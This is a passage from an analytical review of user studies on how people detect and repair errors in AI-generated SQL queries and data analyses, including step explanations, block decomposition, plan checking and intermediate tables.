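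Participants repaired 36% of hard queries with the steps and 21% by hand, but this may be weak evidence that steps help where they are most needed. All the accuracy figures in the breakdown by difficulty are multiples of one-fourteenth, so each may rest on as few as 14 tasks, in which case the 36% and 21% would be five repairs and three. The figures for particular kinds of error are also unreliable, because two of the paper's tables disagree. One gives an average repair rate of 30% for grouping errors and the other gives 55%.

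Even the overall comparison could have missed a moderate benefit, such as a ten-point improvement in repair, though it makes a large improvement unlikely under these conditions. The 26 participants together completed about 143 tasks with each interface. If all these tasks were independent, the margin of error on the one-point difference between steps and hand editing would be about 12 points either way.

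Participants nonetheless preferred the steps. Half of them ranked the steps most useful, and nobody ranked them last. In the questionnaire, most found the steps effective for identifying the wrong part of a query, but half did not find them useful for repairing it. Participants had to edit the SQL directly to add, remove or rearrange clauses, because the menus did not support those changes. They also had little help checking their changes, and one said, "I did not trust my own edits".

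### What the repair experiment left out

Participants in this experiment first watched a tutorial on fixing errors, and every query they were then given was wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often users reject correct queries. It also doesn't show how often users notice wrong ones, because Ning and colleagues discarded the tasks in which someone clicked "Next" without changing the query (less than 10% of the data). Some of those participants may have given up, but others may have missed the error and thought the query was right.

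The researchers also counted a task toward the baseline if the participant had the steps available but ignored them and edited the SQL by hand. Experienced users did this often, using the steps in 53% of the tasks that offered them, compared with 84% for intermediate users and 86% for novices. If everyone attempted the same number of tasks, experienced users supplied about 34% of the tasks in the baseline but only 19% of those in the steps condition.

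One experienced participant said that most errors were visible "at first glance", which suggests that the tasks moved to the baseline were also easier than average. Both effects probably raised the score for hand editing and hid some of the benefit of the steps. Analyzing the results by assigned interface, whether or not people used it, would have avoided this problem but understated any benefit to people who used the steps.

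*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), the extended journal version of Ning, Tian and colleagues' 2023 paper, reports the same user experiment and adds an analysis of errors by a system based on GPT-4. Of the 304 questions that this system got wrong, at least one of the older systems also got 280 wrong, but the mistakes were often different. When all four systems got a question wrong, their errors affected the same parts of the SQL in only 7.8% of cases. The repair rates for the older systems' queries are therefore a poor guide to how often users would fix GPT-4's errors, and an even poorer guide for current models.

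### Answering questions with STEPS and SQLucid

The experiments on STEPS and SQLucid were closer to ordinary use. Participants read a task, typed a question in their own words and received a query with its result. They then had to decide whether the query was right and correct it if necessary. Each experiment compared STEPS or SQLucid with reconstructions of DIY and MISP. Participants had 10 minutes with each tool to work on eight tasks, two from each of the benchmark's four levels of difficulty. In the SQLucid study, all three tools used SmBoP to write the SQL, so the first queries were about equally good.

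Most participants knew little SQL. Only four of the 24 participants in the STEPS study and five of the 30 in the SQLucid study could write it fluently.

| Study | Tool | Tasks completed, of 8 | Completed correctly | Accuracy on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS | STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |
| STEPS | DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| STEPS | MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |
| SQLucid | SQLucid | 6.6 | 5.6 | 85% |
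| SQLucid | DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 67% |
| SQLucid | MISP | 3.0 | 1.6 | 56% |

The last column excludes tasks that people skipped or had no time for. This affects one of the SQLucid paper's main claims, that participants raised accuracy from 48% to 85%. The 48% is the share of assigned tasks for which the first query was right, but the 85% is the share of completed tasks that participants got right. With SQLucid, participants correctly completed about 5.6 of the eight assigned tasks, or 70%. That is still clearly better than 48%, and much better than the 44% they achieved with DIY and the 20% with MISP.

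After using each tool, participants rated their confidence in the final queries on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 6.4 for SQLucid, 5.3 for DIY and 3.8 for MISP. Participants were fairly confident with DIY even though their answers were wrong on a third of the tasks they completed with it. Because they gave only one rating per tool, the ratings can't show whether they were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

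A second SQLucid experiment, with eight people, tested what the highlights and intermediate results added. With the editable sentences alone, participants completed 4.9 of 8 tasks, and 81.6% of those were correct. With both additions, they completed 6.4, and 84.3% were correct. The 2.7-point gain in accuracy is small for a group of this size, with standard deviations of 8 to 16 points. The additions seem mainly to have saved time, and accuracy did not fall. Every version had the editable sentences, so the experiment did not test how well people would do without them.

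Tian and colleagues also tested STEPS with a simulated user, a program that compared each query with the reference and corrected every wrong step. These corrections raised the share of SmBoP's queries that returned the right result from 66% to 97%. STEPS can therefore repair nearly any benchmark query once someone has found the error and described the correction. But the program found errors by checking the reference, so the test provides no evidence that people can find them.

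The experiments are not independent, because Yuan Tian, Toby Jia-Jun Li and Tianyi Zhang co-wrote the papers on STEPS and SQLucid and both versions of the study by Ning and colleagues. They helped design the new tools and reconstruct the older ones used for comparison. The STEPS and SQLucid results are also unusually similar. The average number of tasks completed with DIY was the same in both studies, as was the average with MISP, and sessions averaged 79 minutes in both. A participant labelled P12 makes nearly the same remark about learning SQL in each paper. Whatever the reason, it would be unwise to count the two studies as separate confirmations.

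### Why editable steps did better

The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because they come from different comparisons. Ning and colleagues found that DIY-style steps were about as good as editing SQL by hand. The later experiments found that editable steps were better than DIY and MISP, but did not include hand editing as a baseline. Editable steps may therefore be better than DIY but no better than hand editing for people who know SQL.

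The ability to edit SQL probably explains much of the difference. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, participants could still change the query themselves when a menu or chatbot couldn't make the change they needed. Participants in the STEPS study could see the SQL but not edit it, so an error that the tool couldn't repair was likely to remain.

We can roughly estimate how much this mattered from the SQLucid figures. About half of the first queries were right. If participants left those alone, and were equally likely to complete a task whether its first query was right or wrong, they must have repaired about 71% of the wrong queries with SQLucid, 37% with DIY and 10% with MISP. The real rates were probably somewhat lower, because tasks with a right first query take less time, so participants were more likely to complete them. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, where participants could edit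 queries by hand, they repaired 56% with DIY and 53% with MISP. The two studies used different tasks, but MISP's low rate in the later SQLucid study is consistent with people depending on it to make the repair.

Participants' comments support this too. In the STEPS study, 11 of the 24 said that DIY's menus limited the changes they could make, and 12 complained that MISP's way of asking for feedback was inefficient. In the earlier experiment, one participant asked the MISP chatbot to change an output column, and it also changed a column in the join.

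Accuracy was higher in the SQLucid study than in Ning and colleagues' experiment (67% against 56% with DIY) because people in the SQLucid study started with a correct query about half the time. Users of every tool in that study had this head start, so it doesn't explain why people did better with SQLucid's editable steps than with DIY. In the STEPS study, training may explain a little of the advantage over DIY, since the STEPS tutorial lasted six minutes and the DIY tutorial two.

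Differences between the models probably don't explain the conflict, because SmBoP generated the queries for SQLucid and was one of the three sources of errors in Ning and colleagues' experiment. But the models used do limit how far the results apply to current systems. None of these experiments tested whether step-by-step explanations help people with the silent errors that large language models make.

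It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from explaining the query in steps. The SQLucid study adapted its version of DIY from Ning and colleagues' reconstruction, which already broke the query into explained steps. SQLucid's advantage over DIY therefore more likely came from the editing, the highlights or the better wording than from the use of steps.

### Finding an error without being told about it

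People normally have to notice an error before they can repair it, so the estimated 71% repair rate suggests that SQLucid's users noticed at least 71% of the wrong queries in the tasks they completed. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 37% for DIY, but the real figure could be far higher because users may have noticed errors that DIY's menus couldn't repair. The entire gap between the tools could come from errors that people noticed with both but could repair only with SQLucid.

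Tian and colleagues interpret wrong answers among completed tasks as cases in which participants thought the query was correct. On that interpretation, participants accepted a wrong query in 33% of completed tasks with DIY and 15% with SQLucid. These figures are the experiments' closest measure of overreliance, but they are not overreliance rates, because the completed tasks include some that began with a correct query. The figures also combine errors that participants never noticed with failed repairs. Participants had ten minutes for eight tasks, so some may have submitted answers they doubted, although they were allowed to skip tasks.

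Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many wrong first queries people accepted unchanged. The SQLucid paper divides the tasks into those where the first query was right and nobody edited it (48%), those where it was wrong and took an average of 1.8 edits to fix (47%), and those where the participant rephrased the question or skipped the task (5%). No category covers wrong queries that people accepted unchanged or right queries that they made wrong by editing, even though 15% of the completed tasks ended with a wrong answer.

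Most of the evidence that steps help people notice errors is therefore participants' opinions. In both groups of experiments, participants said that shorter sentences made problems easier to find, and they may be right. But in one example from Ning and colleagues, a participant became suspicious because a step returned no rows, which is a much clearer warning than a plausible average of 90.

### Novices and people who read SQL

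Ning and colleagues conclude that DIY's approach is more useful for non-experts, based on how often people used it and what they said about it. They do not report repair accuracy by level of experience. The steps may have helped novices while slowing down experts, and the overall average would not show it. The case for showing steps to experienced users is weak in this experiment, since they skipped the steps in nearly half of the tasks and one called them "very redundant and time-consuming".

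In the SQLucid study, participants who had never used SQL completed on average 5.4 of the eight tasks correctly with SQLucid, those who knew the basics completed 5.7, and fluent users completed 5.9. With DIY, the same groups completed 3.3, 3.5 and 3.8. SQLucid added just over two correct tasks for each group, with no sign that novices gained more than experts. But there were only five fluent users, and they had to make their corrections in ordinary language. If they had been allowed to edit the SQL, they might have done better than 5.9 and had less use for the step-by-step explanations.

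The 15 participants who had never used SQL could not realistically have edited a query by hand. Their results are the best evidence for editable steps, because they show that people like the shop's manager can correct many wrong queries without learning the language. The manager would still need to recognise that "and table items" is a mistake, and the results reported from these experiments don't show how often people who don't know SQL noticed a join that repeats rows.

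## Do users catch more errors when they judge each part of a query separately?

The steps in DIY and STEPS restate the code, so users have to work out what each step should have done. Zhang and colleagues built DecoVal to give users a sub-question to compare with each block of a query. In their small user study, people who read SQL caught far more wrong queries this way than when they judged each query as a whole. In larger tests, language models acting as validators also caught more errors with blocks, but much of that gain came from making more judgments per query.

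### Cutting a query into blocks

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a question from TPC-H, a standard benchmark for business databases. The question asks for the average yearly revenue from small order lines, for parts of one brand and container type. An order line is small if its quantity is below 20% of the average quantity for the same part. The query therefore has to find the right parts, work out a threshold for each one, compare every order line with the threshold for its part, and add up the revenue. DecoVal divides this work into four blocks:

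| Block | Sub-question | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Which parts have the brand "Brand#23" and the container "MED BOX"? | nothing |
| B2 | What is 20% of the average quantity for a given part? | a part number |
| B3 | Which order lines for the parts in B1 are below the threshold for their part? | B1 and B2 |
| B4 | What is the total revenue per year from those order lines? | B3 |

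In SQL, B2 looks roughly like this, where `x` is the part number that B3 supplies:

```sql
SELECT 0.2 * AVG(l_quantity)
FROM lineitem
WHERE l_partkey = x;
```

If the model leaves out the last line, the query compares the quantity on every order line with 20% of the average over all parts. For example, a database might contain only two parts, with equally many order lines for each. Orders average 10 units per line for part A and 50 for part B. The thresholds should be 2 and 10, but the faulty query uses 6 for both. It wrongly includes an order line for 4 units of part A and leaves out one for 8 units of part B.

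In the full query, this condition looks like a sensible limit on quantity. The mistake is easier to see in B2, because the sub-question is about a given part and the SQL doesn't include one.

When users judge B3, they assume that B1 and B2 return what their descriptions say, so they can think about one step at a time. DecoVal rejects the whole query if the user rejects any block.

The blocks must recombine into a query that returns the same result as the original on every database the schema permits, including duplicate rows and mistakes. Otherwise, the user would be judging a different query. A language model asked to split the query might correct or introduce an error unnoticed, so DecoVal uses fixed rules like those database software uses to plan how to run a query. The rules can change the order of joins, move a filter or turn an inner query into a separate block. DecoVal then recombines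 the finished blocks and checks that they still match the original.

If the sub-questions fit together, a wrong query must contain at least one block that fails to answer its sub-question. But a correct query can also contain a failing block. For example, the sub-question for B1 might mention a condition that the query applies only in B3. A careful user would reject B1, and DecoVal would then reject the correct query.

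### Where the sub-questions come from

A language model writes each block's sub-question from the user's question, the relevant part of the schema, the names of the block's output columns and parameters, and the sub-questions and SQL of the later blocks that use the block's result. It does not receive the block's own SQL, so the sub-question describes what the block should do, and the user compares that with what the SQL does. For a similar reason, round-trip critique hides the user's question from the model that translates the SQL.

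The shop's faulty average shows why this separation matters. Suppose one block joins orders to items and another averages the order values. A model given only the manager's question and the averaging step would probably describe the first block's expected output as "each order with its value". The block's SQL returns order 1 three times, so a user who reads SQL can see the mismatch. If the model had also been given the join, it might have written "each order item with the value of its order", and the SQL would have matched that description.

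DecoVal also makes a separate model call to describe what each block returns, based on its SQL. The user sees this description when judging later blocks that use the result. In the shop example, the description might be "one row per order item", which gives the user another chance to notice the problem when judging the average.

DecoVal also lists facts that the schema guarantees. In the TPC-H example, it shows that B1 has only one row for each part, so joining B1 to the order lines cannot repeat a line. It could not give this guarantee for the shop's items table, but users may not notice that a guarantee is missing. A missing guarantee also doesn't prove that rows repeat, because DecoVal's rules don't derive every fact that holds.

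The sub-questions are not fully independent of the query, because the model that writes them is given the SQL of later blocks. A mistake in that SQL can affect the sub-question for an earlier block. The model can also misinterpret the user's question. A bad sub-question may make a correct block look wrong or lead the user to accept a faulty one. Zhang and colleagues describe finding a more reliable way to write sub-questions as an open problem.

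### How DecoVal decides where to cut

Small blocks are easier to judge, but they require more judgments and more descriptions of inputs. DecoVal scores each possible decomposition by how reliably a particular validator should be able to judge it, and picks the highest-scoring one.

The score depends on a profile that sets how much of each SQL feature the validator can comfortably handle in one block. The default limits include two joins, three conditions, and four tables or other inputs. A block within all the limits loses nothing. For anything above a limit, DecoVal calculates

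excess = (amount − limit) / limit

and multiplies the block's score by 2 to the power of minus the excess. A block with five joins has an excess of (5 − 2) / 2 = 1.5, so its score is 2^−1.5, or about 0.35, before any other feature counts. If the block also has eight conditions, the excess for conditions is about 1.67 and the score falls to 0.11.

A block also loses points if its result means little to a reader. A language model rates whether the result makes sense by itself and whether it corresponds to something in the question. "Parts of this brand" rates high on both. If the model can describe a result only as "the rows of one table joined with another", and the result matches no phrase in the question, the block's score is multiplied by 0.71. The last block is exempt because it answers the user's question directly.

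Finally, every judgment multiplies the total by about 0.999. The following table shows how these parts combine for a query with five joins, if no other feature exceeds its limit:

| Blocks | Joins in each | Score if intermediate results are meaningful | Score if they are vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 0.706 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 2, 2 and 1 | 0.997 | 0.498 |

DecoVal would choose three blocks if the intermediate results were meaningful, but two if they were vague. In the vague case, two and three blocks would tie without the penalty for an extra judgment. That penalty is so small that it matters only in close cases like this one. The block limits and the penalty for vague results are the main safeguards against needless cuts, because a further cut cannot improve the score once every block is within its limits.

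DecoVal would present the shop's faulty average as a single block with the manager's original question, because the query has one join, two tables and one average, all within the default limits. Users would get no help from decomposition on queries this short unless their profile set much lower limits.

The score is best treated as a way to rank decompositions, not as the probability that someone will judge a query correctly. The 305 queries that Zhang and colleagues later gave to language models had an average complexity penalty equivalent to a score of about 0.013 when left whole, yet someone who flipped a coin would still judge half of them correctly. The researchers set the limits from earlier findings about common SQL errors and their own judgment of difficulty, not from the performance of particular validators.

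### The experiment with people

Zhang and colleagues invited 218 students who had taken a database course, and 20 volunteered. Each participant judged one query for each of two questions about university enrolment. Half saw the first query whole and the second in blocks, and the other half saw the reverse. The researchers supervised the sessions, and nobody consulted a language model. In both conditions, participants saw the SQL but not its results.

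One question asked for the most popular subject in each large engineering department during one term. The other asked for each subject's enrolment to be labelled high, low or average for its department. There were four wrong queries, two for each question:

- One looked for the department's highest enrolment across all terms instead of the requested term.
- One kept a single subject when several tied for the highest enrolment.
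- One checked whether enrolment was "average" before checking whether it was "high", using a condition that high enrolments also met, so it never labelled any subject "high".
- One calculated the department's average with whole-number division, which dropped the decimals.

After the researchers dropped one correct query per question because too few people had judged it, 17 judgments remained in each condition.

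| | Whole query | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries rejected, first question | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Wrong queries rejected, second question | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Wrong queries rejected, total | 4 of 11 (36%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Correct queries accepted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Median time on wrong queries | 486 seconds | 931 seconds |
| Median time on correct queries | 947 seconds | 708 seconds |

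Zhang and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in errors caught. Fisher's exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would make chance an unlikely explanation if the 22 judgments of wrong queries were independent. They are not, because some participants contributed a judgment to each condition and all the judgments concern the same four errors.

The real improvement could also be much smaller than 55 percentage points. Even if the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from 11% to 69% for whole queries and from 59% to nearly 100% for blocks.

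In nine of the ten rejections with blocks, participants rejected the faulty block or one that used its result. In the tenth, the participant rejected an unrelated block, so they may have reached the right verdict without finding the mistake. If we count only the other nine as correct detections, and assume that all four people who rejected a whole query did so for the right reason, the p-value rises to about 0.08. Knowing which block is wrong should make a query easier to repair, but participants did not try to repair any.

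Participants took about twice as long on wrong queries when they judged blocks, but the reason is unclear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judging a whole query could stop reading once they found the error, while those judging blocks had to continue through the rest. In practice, users could stop at the first block they reject. Early stopping may not fully explain the difference, however, because only four of the 11 people who judged a wrong query as a whole rejected it. Six of the 11 finished within the median of 486 seconds, so at least two accepted a wrong query in that time, which is about half the median for accepting a correct whole query. Some participants may therefore have read too quickly, and having to judge each block may have helped by slowing them down.

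The experiment can't isolate the effect of judging each part separately. The block condition included smaller pieces of SQL, sub-questions, descriptions of inputs and several required verdicts, any of which might have produced the improvement. A useful comparison would show people the whole query with the same sub-questions and ask for a single verdict.

The study's design also limits how far its results apply. It used only two questions, both about the same database tables. The researchers gave the columns clear names and made the questions precise, but real databases often lack clear column names, and managers often ask imprecise questions. None of the errors was a join that repeats rows, and few of the judgments concerned correct queries. The shop's manager could not use the same display, because judging a block still means reading its code.

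### Earlier experiments with people

An earlier study, *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (Eyal, Bachar and colleagues, 2023), found almost the opposite pattern. It introduced QPL, a language that expresses a query as numbered steps, such as reading a table, filtering it or joining two earlier results. Four software engineers who were not SQL experts judged complex queries, half in SQL and half in QPL. The queries came from models available in 2023, whose errors may differ from those of current models.

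The engineers rejected wrong queries about as often in QPL (53%) as in SQL (50%). But they accepted 79% of correct queries in QPL and only 25% in SQL, so with SQL they rejected correct queries more often than wrong ones. Eyal and colleagues conclude that QPL helps people detect incorrect queries, but nearly all the improvement in their data came from engineers rejecting fewer correct queries.

QPL's steps had no sub-questions, and the engineers gave one verdict on the whole plan. This might explain why they caught few additional errors, though an experiment with four people is too small to confirm it. The result suggests that breaking a query into parts may not be enough to help people find mistakes.

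*Scrutinizer* (2020), a system for checking numerical claims in reports, asks experts about one fragment of a query at a time. Seven experts at the International Energy Agency tried to verify as many claims as they could in 20 minutes. The four who used the system checked about 23 each, compared with about 7 for the three who worked by hand. Those using the system made few mistakes, and in every case they had marked a correct claim as wrong. The experiment is good evidence that asking about a query's parts separately can save time. It is weaker evidence about catching errors in AI-generated queries, because the experts were checking claims in a report and used the queries only to do that.

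### Larger tests with language models

Zhang and colleagues also used language models as validators, which let them test GPT-6 Luna's 305 queries instead of six. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged each query once as a whole, several times as a whole, or block by block. When it judged the whole query several times, it made as many judgments as the query had blocks, and a single rejection was enough to reject the query.

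| Method | Wrong queries rejected, of 243 | Correct queries rejected, of 62 | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole query, one judgment | 61 | 6 | 25.1% | 9.7% | 0.63 |
| Whole query, repeated judgments | 83 | 6 | 34.2% | 9.7% | 0.89 |
| Blocks | 97 | 8 | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.88 |

Users caught more errors when they judged each block separately than when they judged the whole query at once. Of the errors caught by only one method, users caught 49 by judging blocks and 13 by judging the whole query. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001 in McNemar's test, which compares paired verdicts).

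Blocks have a much smaller advantage over repeated judgments of the whole query. Judging the whole query several times produced 22 of the 36 additional detections. Blocks caught another 14 errors but also rejected two more correct queries, and sensitivity (d′) was practically the same. With only 62 correct queries, the two extra false rejections could easily be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether blocks improve judgment or mainly give the model more chances to reject a query. People might benefit more from blocks than models do, since a person will probably tire of reading the same long query four times.

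The benefit was greater for complex queries. When Zhang and colleagues divided the queries into quarters by complexity, blocks raised the catch rate by about 10 to 13 percentage points in the two simpler quarters and by 17 to 20 points in the two more complex ones. The overall gains ranged from 7.0 to 16.9 points across the three models they tested (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra).

Choosing the cuts carefully made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers cut each query at random permitted places, into as many blocks as DecoVal would have used, it caught 39.1% of the errors instead of 39.9% and accepted one fewer correct query. Cutting wherever the original SQL contained a subquery or other named part was worse on balance. GPT-5.6 Sol then caught 42.0% of the errors but accepted only 46 of the 62 correct queries, compared with 53 when DecoVal chose the cuts. These results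 give little support to the reliability model beyond the general idea of cutting up complex queries. The experiment with people did not compare different ways of cutting, so the reliability model's choices might still matter more to people.

Queries can also be cut too finely. When the researchers halved all the limits, the average query had 7.9 blocks instead of four. Compared with judging whole queries, each model's catch rate rose by 27 to 35 percentage points, but its false rejection rate rose by about as much. Making more judgments would by itself cause some of the extra false rejections. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly rejected about 3.4% of sound blocks independently, it would reject 12.9% of correct queries with four blocks and 24% with eight. But it rejected at least 38% with the finer cuts. The smaller blocks therefore seem to have been harder to judge in at least some cases, perhaps because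 the necessary information was in another block.

Splitting queries into blocks made GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reject more queries without making them much better at choosing which ones to reject. For each model, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct queries accepted changed by less than 3 points between whole queries and the finest blocks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that average was 5.8 points higher with the default blocks than with whole queries. Adding blocks to round-trip critique raised catches from 43 to 153 and false rejections from 3 to 26.

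All these figures depend on the benchmarks' labels, and Alrashed and colleagues found many flawed labels in three older benchmarks. For most of the 305 queries, the label was "correct" if the query returned the expected rows on one database. If a validator rejected a query because of a real mistake that didn't affect those rows, the rejection would be counted as false. This could make finer blocks look worse than they are, although it seems unlikely to explain such a large increase.

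### Errors visible only in the whole query

The 13 errors that GPT-5.6 Sol caught only in the whole query include mistakes in how the steps fit together. In one case, a join kept rows that had no match in the other table, leaving blanks in that table's columns. The calculations ignored those blanks, but a later grouping turned each one into an extra row of the result. DecoVal put the join and the grouping in separate blocks, each of which had a suitable sub-question and looked right in isolation.

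The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose one block lists all customers with their orders, including customers who have never ordered anything, and another block groups the list by order status. Customers without orders have no status, so they form an extra group with a blank label. Each block is reasonable on its own, so the user has to consider both to see where the blank group comes from.

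One remedy is to judge the query both block by block and as a whole, and reject it if either check fails. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 110 wrong queries with this rule, compared with 97 when it judged only the blocks, and it rejected at most two more correct queries. An interface could likewise ask people for a final verdict on the whole query after they judge the blocks. This would take more time, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it with their participants.

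### Plans that software can check

Software can check some properties of a query's parts before a person looks at them. *VeriPIE* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends QPL into a plan language called QuerySketch. A language model writes the query as a sequence of steps, and a program checks that each step uses columns that exist and are available at that point, compares values of compatible types and groups data in a permitted way. If a check fails, the program returns an explanation that the model uses to revise the plan, and only plans that pass are translated into SQL.

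With GPT-5.6 Luna, the complete system answered 72.05% of 1,034 benchmark questions correctly, compared with 65.67% for the system it builds on. Little of this gain came from repairing faulty plans, since the system scored 71.76% without that step, only three questions fewer.

Jha and colleagues argue that the plans and check results would help reviewers in financial institutions examine a query, but they ran no user study. They also suggest that a user who doubts the first query could inspect a second candidate, which was correct for 66 questions where the first was wrong. Nobody has measured whether users would know when to switch.

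The checks can show that a plan is well formed, but not that it answers the question. A plan for the shop's faulty average would read the orders and items, join them on the order number, and average the order value. Every column exists and every type is compatible, so the plan would pass the checks and return 90.

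## What do intermediate tables and small test data reveal?

The shop's faulty average passes a plan check, but the mistake is easier to see in the data, where the join turns one order into three rows. Intermediate tables let users look for changes like this without reading SQL.

### What a preview can show

After the join, the shop's intermediate table looks like this:

| Order | Status | Value | Item |
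|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shipped | 120 | desk |
| 1 | shipped | 120 | chair |
| 1 | shipped | 120 | lamp |
| 2 | cancelled | 60 | shelf |
| 3 | shipped | 30 | cushion |

The manager knows that there were three orders, so five rows should look odd. With a longer table, a few counts would show the same problem:

| | Before the join | After the join |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 3 | 5 |
| Different orders | 3 | 3 |
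| Orders that appear more than once | 0 | 1 |
| Missing values | 0 | 0 |

The manager still has to know what each row should represent. Five rows would be right for a question about items sold, but an average of order values needs one row per order.

The number of rows can also stay the same when a join goes wrong. If order 1 contained only the desk and the chair, and order 3 had no recorded items, the join would repeat order 1 and drop order 3. There would still be three rows, but the query would return 100 instead of 70. The number of distinct orders would fall from three to two, so a display should count orders as well as rows.

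Missing values need their own count because SQL's `AVG` skips them. If the value of order 3 were missing, even the query without the join would return 90, the average of the other two orders, and the table would still have three rows. Other mistakes leave all these counts unchanged, such as averaging the value before discounts when the manager wanted the value after them.

### When the error is in rows nobody sees

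Previews usually show only the first rows of a table, which may not contain the error. Suppose the shop has 1,000 orders sorted by date. The first 900 orders contain one item each and are worth 50 each. The last 100 are furniture sets of six items, worth 200 each. The correct average order value is 65, but the join produces 1,500 rows with an average of 110.

A preview of the first ten rows would show ten different orders, each with its correct value. The manager could scroll through 900 rows without finding a repeat, and might trust the result more after checking them. The row count exposes the problem immediately, because it rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

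A random sample is better than the first ten rows but can still miss the error, because ten orders drawn at random from this shop would all be single-item orders about 35% of the time. Small samples like DIY's carry the same risk. A more useful preview would choose rows based on what the step did to them, such as the orders that the join repeated most often and any that it dropped.

### How analysts checked real mistakes

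To see how people use such tables, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, observed 22 employees of a large software company, all with data analysis experience. The employees checked answers from Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that wrote and ran Python code. Eight of the ten analyses used in the study were wrong, and the researchers had not planted any of the errors. The tool dates from 2023, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current models.

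Participants could read the tool's explanation and code and open the original data, the intermediate tables and the result. They could sort and filter each table but could not ask the model follow-up questions. The researchers prepared the intermediate tables themselves and often split one line of code into several steps. Tables that software produces automatically may be less clear.

Each participant checked between one and four analyses, for a total of 52 checks. In 41 of them, participants began by trying to understand the procedure the AI had followed. When they had noticed a possible problem but not yet resolved it, they turned mainly to the data on 17 of 31 occasions.

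What participants noticed often depended on what they already knew. One said that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot" and looked into the procedure. The AI had counted booking rows instead of flights, similar to the shop's mistake of averaging item rows instead of orders. Another participant noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Two noticed that a ranking of Nivea products left out the separate brand "Nivea Men", and one of them filtered the original data by brand to check.

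The paper lists the sequence of steps in every check, so readers can count what people were doing each of the 38 times they noticed a problem. In 30 cases they were focusing on the procedure, and in 24 of those 30 they were also consulting the data. They were looking at data alone in only two cases. Intermediate tables therefore seem most useful next to an account of the steps, although people rarely used the data alone, so they had few chances to find problems that way.

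According to the same list, participants noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks of wrong analyses, but also in 6 of the 13 checks of correct ones, so noticing a problem did not always mean catching an error. One participant compared the row count of a merged table of actors and directors with a quick mental estimate and found a mismatch, but the analysis was correct. Row counts after a join are hard to estimate when a film can have several actors and several directors.

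Checks could also reassure people wrongly. In a task about the languages of shows, one participant wanted to see whether the percentages added up to 100 and said this would make them confident "just at a glance". The AI had calculated the percentages in the wrong direction, so they added up to 100 across languages instead of across genres. The record of this check does not show that the participant noticed a problem. Another participant worked out the expected result from the AI's explanation and code, then accepted the wrong answer because it matched.

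Some participants distrusted the tables. One doubted whether the intermediate steps had divided the data correctly. Gu and colleagues recommend that users distinguish between what a tool calculates from the code and what the model writes, since only the calculated output is sure to reflect the code's mistakes.

The study is qualitative and cannot show whether intermediate tables help people catch more errors. Every participant had the tables, and the paper does not report how many of their final verdicts were right. The tutorial included an error to make participants vigilant, so they may have checked more carefully than they would at work.

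### Showing the steps in spreadsheets and code

Spreadsheet users can inspect an intermediate result as an extra column. *Co-audit* (2023) describes ColDeco, a tool by Ferdowsi and colleagues for checking AI-generated formulas without reading them. In one example, a program combines a person's first, middle and last initials. The user can split the calculation into helper columns, each with a plain-language description. One of these columns holds the first two initials.

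ColDeco also provides row summaries, which point users to rows that may need a closer look, including those far down the table. If the formula fails for people without a middle name, for example, the first such person might be in row 4,000. Helper columns suit calculations that produce one value for each existing row. They would help less with the shop's join, which creates new rows.

For longer analyses, *WaitGPT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) turns the model's code into an interactive diagram. The diagram appears step by step in real time, so users can follow the analysis before it finishes. They can inspect the data at each step and change an operation directly in the diagram. BobFlow, by Bai, Huang and Li, likewise presents an AI agent's work as a flow of data instead of a script.

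Datamations, which Pu, Kross and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses animation to explain the steps of an analysis. An animation of the shop's join could show order 1 splitting into three rows, which is hard to overlook. Gu and colleagues considered displays like Datamations for their study but chose ordinary tables because people have to learn how to read custom graphics.

With any of these displays, the manager would still have to look at the right step and recognise that the repeated order is a mistake.

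### Checks on request in MUSE

*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests ways to check an AI agent's data analyses. The system runs alongside the agent, summarises its logs at five levels of detail and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. In the verification layer, users can highlight a figure and choose "Help me verify" to see several ways to check it. After the user picks one, the system inspects the relevant files and, if necessary, writes and runs a script without changing the analysis.

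In the paper's example, a sales manager asks MUSE to check a score for how closely a model's predictions match actual sales. MUSE recalculates the score and gets the same number, which confirms the arithmetic but not the data behind it. Recalculating the shop's average from the joined table would likewise return 90 again. Comparing the number of rows with the number of orders would expose the error, but MUSE would have to propose that check and the manager would have to choose it.

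Chen and colleagues tested MUSE with 15 people in three groups of five. Each person had up to 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting which customers would cancel a subscription. The first group saw the agent's raw logs, the second saw summaries and warnings modelled on DiLLS, an earlier system, and the third used MUSE. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, so this is one of the few such studies with recent models. The agents rarely crashed, but their results often contained silent errors.

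| | Raw logs | DiLLS-style summaries | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks, of 10 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Average number of warnings fixed | no warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Average confidence in the results | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

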